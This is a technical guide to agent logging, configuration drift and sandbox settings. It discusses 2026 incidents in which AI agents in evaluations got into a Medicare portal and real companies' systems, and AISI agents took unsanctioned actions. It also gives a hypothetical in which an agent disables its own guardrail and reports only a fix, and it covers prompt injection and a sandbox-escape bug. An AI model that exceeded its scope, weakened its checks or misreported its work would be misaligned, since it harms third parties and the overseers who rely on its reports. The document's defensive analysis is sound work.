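In August 2025 the developer panilya reported, in *trace_include_sensitive_data=False does not apply to agents as tools*, that the SDK's setting for leaving out sensitive data did not apply to agents that another agent called as tools. Their inputs and outputs still appeared in the traces. OpenAI may have fixed this since, but an operator can check the installed version by sending an invented customer name through a sub-agent and searching the traces for it.

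Several settings may control what looks like one log. In *Sensitive data in logs*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer had turned off tracing with one environment variable and set two more to keep model and tool data out of the SDK's logs, but the data still appeared under "Logs" on OpenAI's dashboard. Most likely, the API service keeps its own record of requests, which the developer's local settings don't control.

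Bedrock's logging setting applies to one account in one Region, AWS's term for a geographical group of data centres. If an operator enables logging in Frankfurt and the application switches to Ireland during an outage, Bedrock does not log the calls in Ireland unless logging is also enabled there.

A search can also miss records that exist. The OpenTelemetry conventions still have the status "Development", so field names may change. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* specifies that existing packages should, by default, keep the version of the conventions they already use and offer the newest one as an option. Two agents in the same company may therefore record the same event under different names. A query for the new name then returns nothing from the agent that uses the old one, just as it would if that agent had done nothing wrong.

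### Sampling, truncation and retention

Full logs are large mostly because each prompt repeats the previous messages. In the earlier example of a 50-turn run with about 1.5 million tokens, the last prompt, of 54,000 tokens, contains nearly all of the text. Operators can avoid most of this repetition by storing each message once, but many instead reduce the volume in ways that lose information.

Sampling is one way that logging settings leave runs unrecorded. If the harness keeps a random 10% of runs, an incident confined to one run has a 90% chance of leaving no record. An attack spread over 20 runs has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of appearing in the log at least once. On average, though, the investigator would have only two of the 20 runs and no way of knowing what happened in the others.

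Some systems select which runs to keep after the runs have ended, and keep all those with errors. This works well for debugging but badly for security, because a silent failure produces no error and the system treats the run as routine. It is safer to sample timings and token counts, and to keep every guardrail verdict and every tool call that sends, changes or deletes something.

If a log truncates each tool call to its first 1,000 characters, and the email tool puts the message before the list of recipients, the log omits the recipients of every long email. Storage services may also impose limits. Bedrock can send logs to CloudWatch or to S3, Amazon's file storage. Datadog's *Bedrock model invocation S3 logging should be enabled* warns that large payloads, images and video may exceed CloudWatch's limits, and recommends S3 for a complete record.

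AWS tells operators to confirm that they have selected all data types for logging, whereas the example command from Prowler, an auditing tool for cloud systems, explicitly turns on only text. An operator who copies the command should check the settings for the other types if the agent handles images. The harness should mark any entry it shortens and record the original length, so that an investigator doesn't mistake a fragment for the whole call.

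Retention settings determine how long logs are kept. An operator can't know in advance how long an incident will go unnoticed, so any retention period is a guess, and a short one causes no trouble until someone discovers an incident after its logs have been deleted. Someone may also end the record early. According to AWS, Bedrock keeps logs until somebody deletes the logging configuration, so few people should have permission to delete it.

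### "Checked and allowed" and "never checked"

Many guardrails log only violations, so a tool call with no log entry may have been checked and allowed. It may also have gone through because the check timed out and failed open, the guardrail was off, or the call took a path that the guardrail doesn't cover. The last case was common in Toyoda and colleagues' tests.

Besides "allowed", "denied" and "not completed", the verdict field needs a fourth value, "not checked". A check that never runs can't write a log entry, so the harness has to write it. The harness can set the verdict to "not checked" when the model requests a call and change it only when a check returns a result. If a guardrail is forgotten or disconnected, the log will then show a long series of calls marked "not checked". A call that bypasses the harness still leaves no entry, so finding it requires an independent record, such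 as one from the operating system.

The log should record whether and when the harness executed the call, separately from the verdict, because a call can run despite a "denied" verdict in observe mode or when the check runs in parallel.

### What a full log collects

Agents read files and databases that often contain secrets, and a log with full content keeps copies of them. If an agent reads a settings file with a password on the second turn of a 50-turn run, the harness includes the password in the next 48 requests. A log of full requests then holds 48 copies, and deleting one entry leaves the other 47. More people can usually read the log than the database the secrets came from, because developers use the log to find faults and an outside monitoring company may store it.

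Redaction removes or replaces sensitive values. The simplest method drops the value of any argument with a name such as "password". Patterns can find values with a fixed format, such as card numbers and many API keys. Names and medical details in ordinary sentences have no fixed format, so finding them takes a language model or another trained classifier, which will miss some. Redaction should happen before the log entry leaves the harness, because a monitoring company that redacts on arrival has already received the data.

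Too much redaction destroys evidence. In the retailer's case, the recipient's address is personal data, but it is also the one thing the retailer needs to know. A harness can replace each address with a code, using the same code every time that address appears. An investigator can then see that the agent wrote to the same unknown recipient in nine runs, and only a few people need access to the key that turns codes back into addresses. The codes must be calculated with a secret key, because anyone can match ordinary hashes to addresses or phone numbers by hashing a list of likely ones and comparing the results.

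The log also needs protection from the agent. An agent that can write to its log can alter the evidence, deliberately or while tidying up files, and an agent that can read the log may repeat one customer's data to another. Datadog's *Bedrock model invocation logging should be enabled* instructs operators to keep Bedrock logs out of publicly accessible storage. Prowler recommends encryption, a set retention period, and access only for those who need it. An AWS module, documented in *Bedrock Settings*, creates a separate encryption key and separate storage for these logs. But Bedrock sends logs only to storage in the same account and Region, so an administrator who controls the agent's whole account could delete the log unless the operator copies it to an account run by someone else.

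### Choosing a setting for the deployment

How much content to log depends on how much harm the agent could do and how sensitive its data is. An agent that answers questions from a public manual can do little harm, so tool names, verdicts and times are probably enough. Full content is worth logging in a test environment with invented data, because the only drawback is the storage it takes up and an agent is most likely to do something unexpected during tests.

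Logging settings are harder to choose for the retailer's email agent, because it can send messages and handles personal data. A reasonable compromise is to keep all six fields for a year, with codes in place of names and addresses, and to keep the full text for three months in storage that only two or three investigators can open. A hospital might keep the text for less time, and a bank whose agent makes payments might keep it for longer, because the bank may have to show a customer exactly what the agent received. An operator who can't afford to keep everything should drop the text of harmless lookups before dropping the arguments of calls that change something.

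### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, did not notice. In November the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses these documents to set out the sequence of events.

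| Date in eastern Australia | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |

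Other accounts, including The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), date the access to 18 June. Both dates are probably right, because the agent entered the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. Anyone comparing the two organisations' logs would need entries that include a time zone.

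The delays show why the retention period matters. If OpenAI had deleted its records after 30 days, its security team would have had no record to find in August. A 60-day limit would have kept the record until the team found it, but not until the email to Services Australia, unless somebody had saved a copy. The portal's logs had to be kept for 84 days to be useful when the agency's investigation began. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI's wider review of its agents' tests goes back to November 2025, which requires about 11 months of records.

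OpenAI found the incident by reviewing the records of billions of past runs. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company was then reviewing about 50 petabytes of data at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. The evidence had therefore existed since June, but nobody at OpenAI acted on it for weeks. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the inquiry on 6 October that the company now monitors tests in real time and that an alarm goes off when a model uses the internet in a forbidden way. According to TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza*, he said this allowed OpenAI to notify the New South Wales government of a later breach within 48 hours.

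Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

The two sides' first public statements left it unclear whether the agent had broken in. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Albanese said the agent had found a way round blocks that told it "no". A day later, *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported that archived copies of the portal's code directed visitors to an address that required no authentication. On that evidence, the agent may only have followed the site's directions, in which case the fault would be a configuration error by the portal's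 operator.

Later evidence makes that reading less likely. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, acknowledges that its models accessed government sites in ways "they were not authorised to". In a more specific email on 10 September, OpenAI's security team wrote that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface, with no account or password. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file and read it back. Following a link does not let a visitor create files on the server. Martin's finding may still be correct, since missing authentication could have let the agent reach the flaw. The portal may well have had both a configuration error and a software bug.

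The activity logs could answer most of the remaining questions. Neither side had released them by 25 September, and the documents tabled in November are correspondence, not logs. OpenAI's log of the run, if it has full content, would show whether the server refused the agent before the agent tried another way, what the agent sent, and what the server returned. The portal's log could confirm the order of the requests, although web servers often record only the address and outcome of a request, not the text sent with it. Neither log could show whether Services Australia had meant the address to be open, which would take a record of the portal's approved configuration.

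How reassuring OpenAI's review is also depends on what the company logged. It found "no evidence" that the model had accessed patient-level records or credentials. That is strong evidence that the model did not if the logs contain every response from the server, but very weak evidence if they contain only the names of the tools it called. Dave Orr of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told the inquiry that his company had looked for similar cases and found none. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts, according to TVN24, but could find only what it had recorded and kept.

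### Legal duties to keep logs

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, which include many systems for hiring or credit scoring, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it operates. Articles 19 and 26 require the system's provider and the organisation using it to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise.

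These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

Keeping logs for six months would have been enough in the Medicare case, where the longest delay was under three months. But the Act prescribes specific log fields only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. For other high-risk systems, it does not explicitly require logs to contain guardrail verdicts or the effective configuration. The retailer's email agent is probably not high-risk, so its operator would have to set a retention period without guidance from the Act, within the limits of data-protection law.

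## How settings change after deployment

An operator who logs the effective configuration may find that it no longer matches the approved one. This gap, called configuration drift, can grow without anyone deciding to weaken a protection, because a harness reads settings from several places, different people write them, and an update can change how the harness interprets them.

### How a harness combines its settings

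A harness starts with the developers' defaults, then checks for other values in an organisation's policy, a file in the user's home folder, files in the project, environment variables and command-line options. If two of these sources set the same setting differently, an order of precedence determines which value applies. The table shows the order in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

| Source | Who usually writes it | Rank |
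|---|---|---|
| Organisation policy | An administrator | Highest |
| Command-line settings | Whoever starts the session | Second |
| Personal project file | The user, or Claude Code when the user gives a standing approval | Third |
| Shared project file | The project's developers | Fourth |
| User file | The user | Fifth |
| Product default | Anthropic | Applies if no other source gives a value |

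Environment variables have no fixed precedence relative to settings files. According to Anthropic, ANTHROPIC_MODEL overrides the model named in any settings file, whereas ANTHROPIC_DEFAULT_MODEL applies only if no file names one. An operator has to look up each variable to know whether it will take effect.

The order of precedence applies to settings with a single value. Claude Code combines most lists instead, so if the user file permits two commands and the project file permits three others, the agent may run all five without asking. This is safe for prohibitions, because no file can remove another's entries. But a permission deleted from one file may remain in effect because another file still contains it.

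Files in the same folder can also differ in whether users can override them. Codex gives the system-wide file /etc/codex/config.toml lower priority than the user's own file, according to OpenAI's *Config basics*, so any user can override it. The same folder holds requirements.toml, which contains rules that users cannot override, according to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*. An administrator who puts the company's sandbox rule in config.toml therefore sets only a default that users can change.

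### A merge that loses the stricter policy

Suppose a company installs a Claude Code policy file on every laptop. The file blocks access to two password files, disables the mode in which the agent acts without asking for approval, and bans one MCP server. Months later, another administrator uses Anthropic's web console to set one value, the model that everyone starts with.

Claude Code ranks the console above the laptop file. According to Anthropic's *Managed settings*, by default it uses the highest-ranked organisation source that contains at least one setting and ignores most settings in the others, even those that the chosen source leaves empty.

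| Setting | Laptop file | Console | In force afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the password files | Blocked | Not set | No organisation rule |
| Acting without approval | Disabled | Not set | No organisation rule |
| The unwanted MCP server | Banned | Not set | Banned |
| Default model | Not set | Set | Set |

The ban survives because recent versions of Claude Code read a few settings, including this one, from every organisation source. An administrator who tested only the ban would conclude that the whole file still applied. Claude Code does not warn about the source it skipped. Its "/status" command names that source, but an administrator who ran the command on rollout day would have seen the laptop file in force.

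Setting "managedSourcesBehavior" to "merge" in the console fixes this, but requires version 2.1.242 or later. Claude Code then combines the sources and applies the strictest value of each lock. It also adds the permissions from lower-ranked sources, so Anthropic recommends merging only if administrators control all of them. An administrator cannot make this change in the laptop file, because a lower-ranked source cannot enable merging.

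Codex merges its organisation sources setting by setting, so a lower-priority source can fill gaps left by a higher one. But it doesn't merge rules for groups of users. If one group's rule restricts the sandbox and another's restricts approvals, a user in both groups gets only the first matching rule.

### Exceptions that become permanent

When Claude Code asks for permission to run a shell command, the user can choose "Yes, and don't ask again". Claude Code saves the answer as a rule in the personal project file. The user probably wants only to finish the current task, but the rule applies to later sessions until somebody deletes it. Someone who gives two such approvals a week will have about 100 rules after a year.

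When a user saves an approval in Claude Code, colleagues are unlikely to notice the new rule, because Claude Code keeps the user's personal settings file out of the project's version history. In the VS Code extension, users can also save an approval to the shared project file, which changes the rule for everyone on the project.

The retailer's email agent could have ended up in observe mode much the same way. Perhaps the guardrail blocked too many replies during a sale, an engineer switched it to observe mode for the weekend, and nobody remembered to switch it back on Monday.

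Exceptions are safer if they expire by themselves. Claude Code accepts command-line settings that last for one session. Codex lets users change an organisation's managed defaults during a session but reapplies them at the next start. Expiry by session works well for a developer who restarts the program every day, but less well for a server agent that runs for months.

### Upgrades that change what a setting does

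An upgrade can change the protection a configuration file gives an operator, even if nobody has edited the file. The table lists three such changes in Claude Code.

| Version | Setting | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1.211 | Standing approval given in a subfolder | Saved in that folder | Usually saved for the whole repository |
| 2.1.257 | Project file that turns off approval prompts | Took effect | Ignored |
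| 2.1.273 | Ban on an MCP server in a lower-ranked organisation source | Ignored by default | Enforced |

The last two changes strengthen protection, but only on machines that have the new version. A company running a mix of versions therefore has several effective configurations, even if every machine has identical settings files. Claude Code's "requiredMinimumVersion" setting prevents outdated versions from starting, but it does not end sessions already running.

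File locations can change too. Claude Code does not read policy files from an older Windows location under C:\ProgramData. If a company's installation script still puts the file there, the policy will not take effect on any machine, even though the file is present.

OpenAI still supports managed_config.toml, an older Codex configuration format, but has made part of it stricter. Codex now treats the file's approval and sandbox settings as fixed rules, while its network access setting is only a default that users can change. An administrator who sees that users cannot change the sandbox mode could easily assume that they cannot change network access either.

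### Missing and misspelled settings

Products can respond to the same missing setting in opposite ways. Suppose an administrator turns on a lock that permits only items on the organisation's list, but forgets to supply the list. Codex's lock on internet domains then blocks the domains that users have added, and users will soon report the problem. Claude Code's lock on MCP servers instead lets any server load unless a rule bans it.

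A default can also send data somewhere unexpected. In CrewAI, the planning feature called an OpenAI model even if the user had chosen another provider, and the documentation did not mention this. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2026) reports that one user discovered it when the request failed without an OpenAI key. If a key had been available, planning would probably have worked, and the operator might never have learned that OpenAI was receiving the task descriptions.

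A small typing error can make Claude Code ignore a whole settings file. These files do not allow comments or a comma after the last item in a list. If a user or project file contains such an error, Claude Code shows a dialog at the start of an interactive session. A non-interactive run, which scheduled jobs normally use, skips the file and continues without the prohibitions in it. If an organisation's policy contains an invalid entry, Claude Code still enforces the rest, and some settings fall back to a stricter value until an administrator corrects them. Products can also reject unknown or invalid settings outright, which makes the mistake visible at once.

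Even a correctly written setting may do nothing. Zhang, Zhang and Tan found that in 14 (3.4%) of the 409 fixed bugs they examined across five agent frameworks, the framework silently ignored the user's configuration. In one case, a setting for graphics processors had no effect and all the work ran on the main processor.

For *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short*, Zhu, Mu and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 bug reports from four frameworks, including reports in which the framework's own code was not at fault. Misconfiguration was the most common cause, at 18.9%, compared with 13.4% in an earlier study of deep-learning frameworks. This category covers settings that stopped something from working, such as missing credentials or unregistered tools. Failures that users don't notice would rarely lead to a bug report, so the 18.9% is weak evidence about settings that affect security.

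The two studies seem to disagree about how visible the failures are, but much of the difference is probably due to definitions. Zhang, Zhang and Tan classify 54% of their bugs as crashes or errors, counting any error message from the framework, while Zhu and colleagues classify only 5.5% as crashes. In 3.7% of Zhu and colleagues' reports, the framework accepts an input or a changed setting but does not respond to it. That share is close to the 3.4% for ignored settings in the other study.

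### Settings supplied by a project

A project can contain settings for the agents that work on it. This lets a team share its rules, but a downloaded project from a stranger can also supply settings to the user's agent. Because project settings take precedence over the user's own, they could replace a stricter personal setting.

Codex and Claude Code both make some of these settings depend on whether the user trusts the project. Codex ignores all the settings in an untrusted project. In a trusted one, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, it loads every settings file from the project's top folder down to the current folder, and the file closest to the current folder takes precedence. A file deep inside the project can therefore override a stricter one at the top.

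Claude Code applies a project's prohibitions immediately, but applies its permissions and most of its environment variables only after the user trusts the folder. This is sensible because a hostile project gains little by forbidding things. Claude Code never applies some settings from a project file, including most of those that determine where it sends its usage records.

A trusted folder can become unsafe when its contents change. Someone may check a project in March, trust it, and download a new version of its settings file in June. Claude Code watches its settings files and applies most changes without a restart, so any new permissions in that file could take effect in the middle of a session. Teams should review changes to these files as carefully as changes to code that runs.

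### Agents that can edit their own settings

The retailer's email agent can write to the file that contains its guardrail mode, error policy and iteration limit. Suppose the guardrail is set to block, and it stops a reply because the text contains a customer's address. The agent may look for the cause, find the guardrail mode in the settings file and change it to observe. It has then weakened its own protection by mistake, and it may report only that it fixed a problem and sent the reply.

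An instruction hidden in an email could lead to the same change. A guardrail that checks for suspicious transfers may allow it, because the first action is an ordinary file edit. Deleting the email would not restore the setting. The weaker protection applies from the next turn if the harness reloads its settings during the run. If the harness reads them only at the start, it applies from the next run, when the email may no longer be in the prompt.

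A sandbox can prevent this by making the settings read-only, but it has to cover every file that the harness reads. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) describes a gap in Claude Code's sandbox. One settings file lacked protection in some circumstances, so code confined to the sandbox could add settings that ran outside it after a restart. Anthropic fixed this software bug in version 2.1.2. MITRE's entry recorded no known exploitation in early February 2026. GitHub's *Claude Code has Sandbox Escape via Persistent Configuration Injection in settings.json* (2026) points out that people who update Claude Code manually have to install a later version.

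No OpenClaw file in the survey of public configurations enabled the sandbox, so many agents may lack even an imperfect barrier against changing their own settings. The simplest repair is to have one account own the settings and run the agent from another account that cannot change them. The protection should cover the whole settings folder so that the agent cannot add new files there either. If the agent needs a configuration change, it can propose one in a separate file for a person to apply.

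### Settings controlled by the organisation

Organisation-managed settings are meant to be ones that neither users nor agents can change. If a Codex user chooses a value that the organisation forbids, Codex falls back to a permitted one and notifies the user. In Claude Code, an administrator can deliver the organisation's policy from Anthropic's servers, through device-management software or in a protected system folder. According to Anthropic, only account owners can edit the policy in the web console.

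Local policy files are only as secure as the machine's access rights. An agent that runs with administrator rights can rewrite a policy file in a system folder. On Linux running inside Windows, even an ordinary user can write to Claude Code's policy folder, and Codex on Windows reads its managed defaults from the user's own folder. Administrators should try to edit the file from the agent's account and confirm that the attempt fails.

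A policy also has to reach the place where the agent runs. A Claude Code session in Anthropic's cloud does not read a policy file on the user's laptop, so an organisation that relies on that file needs a server policy as well. Cowork, an agent in Anthropic's desktop app that runs on Claude Code, does not fetch the server policy for Claude Code, but it normally reads the laptop's policy file when it runs on the user's machine.

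Neither policy applies to Cowork when an administrator requires it to run in a full virtual machine, because the laptop's policy file isn't present inside that machine. The virtual machine isolates Cowork more strongly from the laptop, so it may still be worth using.

Codex's cloud policy can fail open. Codex keeps a signed copy on the user's machine and fetches a new one when that copy expires. If it has no valid copy and the download fails, it starts without the cloud policy. An administrator can keep the essential rules in force by installing them in a local requirements.toml file, which Codex applies even when the cloud rules are missing.

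### Agents that nobody uses any more

An agent's settings can become wrong even if nobody changes them. Suppose a marketing team builds an agent for a three-month campaign and gives it access to the customer database. After the campaign, the agent no longer needs any access, but its credentials still work and an outside request may still start it.

Arrakis Security examined thousands of agents in its customers' production systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180, according to Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*. The 60-day figure includes some agents still in use, such as those that prepare quarterly reports and are idle for about 90 days at a time. The 180-day figure is a better estimate of how many have been forgotten, though it would still include agents that run once a year.

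Arrakis also found that 22.9% of all the agents had at least one unsecured trigger, meaning that the agent could not verify the request that started it. About a quarter of the dormant agents could be started from outside the organisation through a webhook (a web address that other programs call) that required no signature to prove who was calling. Dormant agents therefore do not seem much more exposed than the rest. They are more worrying mainly because nobody expects them to run, so nobody is likely to be reading their logs. The configurations of 19% of the agents also contained keys or tokens that never expired.

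A security vendor collected these figures from its own customers, who may have more agents than the average company or look after them better. The percentages should therefore not be read as estimates for all companies, but forgetting an agent is an ordinary mistake, and most large organisations probably have some forgotten agents.

Every agent should have a named owner and an expiry date that the owner can extend. When an agent appears to be unused, the operator can first disable its triggers, which is easy to reverse if someone still needs the agent. The operator can then disable its credentials once the longest normal interval between runs has passed, or immediately if nobody can say what the agent was for.

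## Misconfigured test environments in 2026

A deployed agent usually has several protections, so one wrong setting may do no harm. An agent in a security test often has far fewer. To find out how much damage a model could do, testers switch off the filters that would normally stop an attack and then tell the model to carry one out. The isolation of the test environment is then the main protection for real systems.

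In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each acknowledged that a model under test had got into real companies' systems because an outside tester's environment was connected to the internet by mistake. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately left internet access on, and some of its agents also acted against real people and organisations.

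### What isolation has to do

Many of these tests are capture-the-flag exercises. The tester hides a piece of information, the flag, on a simulated network and tells the agent to break in and retrieve it. Testers make the simulation realistic, so an agent can't easily tell a simulated company's server from a real one. If the agent attacks an address outside the network boundary, it commits a real intrusion.

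Four kinds of setting matter most:

- the network rules, which determine what the test machines can reach;
- the names and addresses of the simulated targets;
- the prompt, which tells the agent what is in scope and whether it has internet access;
- the developer's safeguards, which may be on or off.

These settings have to be consistent. If the network is open but the prompt describes it as closed, the agent has a reason to treat everything it can reach as part of the exercise.

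### One tester's open network

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes test machines that were supposed to be offline but had internet access because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular, the security company that supplied the environment. The prompt told the model that the machines had no internet access. In six runs, the earliest in April, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious case, they reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

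Anthropic found the error only because of another company's incident. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its own test runs for signs of internet access. It stopped all its cyber tests the same day and had identified the three incidents by the next day. The open network had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

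Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July. Irregular notified OpenAI two days later and all the affected developers by the end of the month, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

| Developer | When the test ran | When the developer learned of it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From April | 23–24 July, from its own search | 30 July |
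| OpenAI | Not published | 29 July, from Irregular | 4 August |
| Meta | Not published | Late July, from Irregular | 5 August |
| Google | May | Late July, from Irregular | 18 September |

*Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) gives much the same account as Anthropic. The environment was meant to be isolated and the models were told in the prompt that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Meta has published less. According to a Reuters report in The News, Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that "inadvertently" allowed its model internet access, and said it was still investigating. Irregular replied that this was the same problem Anthropic had already disclosed.

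Google confirmed its case only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it, about four months after the test. In The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), the company says it saw no need for public disclosure because its model had not damaged the three companies it reached. By Google's account, the model stopped once it recognised that the companies were real. Google also believed its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat. That assessment seems too favourable, since the network boundary had failed completely.

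Irregular fixed the problem before Anthropic's announcement. It disabled the affected test, reviewed the logs, and is expanding its manual review of what models do during tests. Anthropic promised more continuous monitoring of its test records and stricter checks on its vendors. Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Google worked with Irregular on changes to the testing process, but does not describe them.

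One wrong setting at a shared supplier affected all four developers, so their disclosures are not evidence of four independent mistakes. An outside tester gives a developer a second opinion on its model, but if most developers use the same tester, an error in that tester's environment can affect much of the industry at once.

### Fictional companies with real names

In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular traces all the disclosures to a single test scenario. Its engineers had invented a company for the scenario and checked that the name was not in use, but missed a little-known real domain. The instructions gave the model the target's name and internal addresses. Most runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a few the model went to the real domain.

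Anthropic's account, by contrast, describes three incidents in three scenarios, and the name clash occurred in only one of them. Similarly, only one of Google's three cases involved a real company with the same name as the fictional one. The clash therefore explains why models attacked one particular company, but the open network better explains the incidents as a group. If Irregular had only changed the name, models could still have reached other real systems.

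It is also not entirely clear why the network was open. Irregular writes that internet access was unintentional, but also that realistic tests sometimes need it. Perhaps the environment allowed access for some tests, and Anthropic assumed its own tests had none. Irregular's plan to document each test's setup and assumptions with its customers would fit that explanation. If that is what happened, each company might have checked the settings against its own understanding of the test and found nothing wrong.

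A name can also become unsafe after the test is built, because someone could register the matching domain later. Irregular now recommends checking names again before each run. Testers can avoid the problem by using names that end in ".test" or ".example", which internet standards reserve from registration. Such names make the simulation less realistic, though, and a model that detects this may behave differently.

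Ordinary companies can make the same mistake. Suppose the retailer tests whether its email agent leaks customers' addresses. It fills a copy of the database with invented customers but leaves the agent connected to the live mail server. If one of the email addresses belongs to a real person, that person receives whatever the agent sends there. The retailer could use addresses at a reserved domain, but it should also disconnect the agent from the live mail server, since a mistyped address could still reach a real person.

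### Why the error lasted for months

Irregular gives several reasons why nobody noticed the incidents. A developer typically wants results within 48 to 72 hours, and the tester runs thousands of simulations in that time. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Monitoring software is of limited use because it flags most of the attacks the model is supposed to carry out.

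Occasional review of transcripts would almost certainly have missed the problem. If one run in 10,000 contains an incident, a reviewer who reads 500 random transcripts has about a 5% chance of seeing one. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would need to read about 30,000.

The problem was much easier to find for someone who knew what to look for. Anthropic found six runs among 141,006 in about two days because it searched for models that had reached the internet rather than for behaviour that looked suspicious. Any successful outside connection from an environment that is meant to be sealed is a fault, whatever the agent was trying to do, so a tester can alert on all such connections without having to tell authorised attacks from unauthorised ones.

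Better still, the tester can check the network boundary before the first run by sending a harmless request to an outside address and confirming that it fails (a canary test). This would have exposed the open network in April without any transcripts. Anthropic lists validating internet access before the tests among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. But the check works only if someone has written down that the network should be closed.

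### AISI's tests with the internet on

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber challenge on two simulated networks with seven models. AISI deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download tools. It also turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, to measure what the models could do without them.

Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Most were part of one agent's sustained attempt to get malicious code accepted into a public software project. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The agents did not break out of the sandbox protecting AISI's other systems.

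On 28 July, three days after the activity began, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Detection took much less time than it did for Irregular's open network, but AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran.

AISI's internet setting was deliberate, but it may still have been a configuration error. AISI acknowledges that it judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

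The prompt was also misconfigured in a number of runs, which led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going outside the permitted scope. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks may push models towards breaking the rules. This cannot fully explain the behaviour, because the agent also acted outside the scope in other runs where it had the instructions it needed.

About 8% of AISI's runs contained an unsanctioned action, while about one in 23,500 of the runs Anthropic searched led to an intrusion. These rates can't be used to compare the danger of deliberate and accidental internet access, because Anthropic counted only successful access to a real organisation's systems, whereas AISI also counted failed attempts and other out-of-scope actions. The tasks also differed, and in many of the runs Anthropic searched, the model may never have had a reason to look outside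 the test environment.

### How much the configuration explains

Anthropic considers its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the fault lay mainly in the test, not in the model's aims. The case for this is strong, because the models were told to attack and falsely assured that nothing they could reach was real, and Anthropic saw no sign that any of them pursued a goal of its own. On a closed network, none of the six runs could have reached a real organisation.

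An open network makes an intrusion possible, but configuration alone cannot explain why the models responded to it differently. Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that the target was real, although in two of its four runs it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet and wrongly concluded that it was not. An internal research model stopped when it found evidence that its target was real. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos 5's conduct fell short of what the company wants, whatever the model believed about its surroundings. It also warns that three isolated incidents in different scenarios are not a controlled comparison, so they do not establish that newer models behave better.

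AISI's results make the behavioural explanation more important, because all seven models were tested with internet access.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of scope in about a fifth of its runs, far more often than the other models. But the runs were not fully independent. One agent left accounts and instructions in public places, and later agents found and used them, so a single early decision may account for several of the nine runs. A weaker model may have stayed within the rules only because it lacked the skill to try anything else.

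Anthropic suggests that its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. AISI's experience casts some doubt on this. According to OpenAI, AISI's prompt identified the permitted networks and named several systems as off limits, but some agents still went beyond those limits. The prompt did not explain what the agents could do on the open internet, so a more complete instruction might have worked better. AISI also cannot yet tell when its agents understood that they were acting on real people.

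Separating the explanations would require running the same models on the same task and varying one thing at a time: the prompt's description of the network, its prohibitions, and whether the task is solvable. The network would have to be a convincing imitation of the internet, because models with real access could cause the harm under study.

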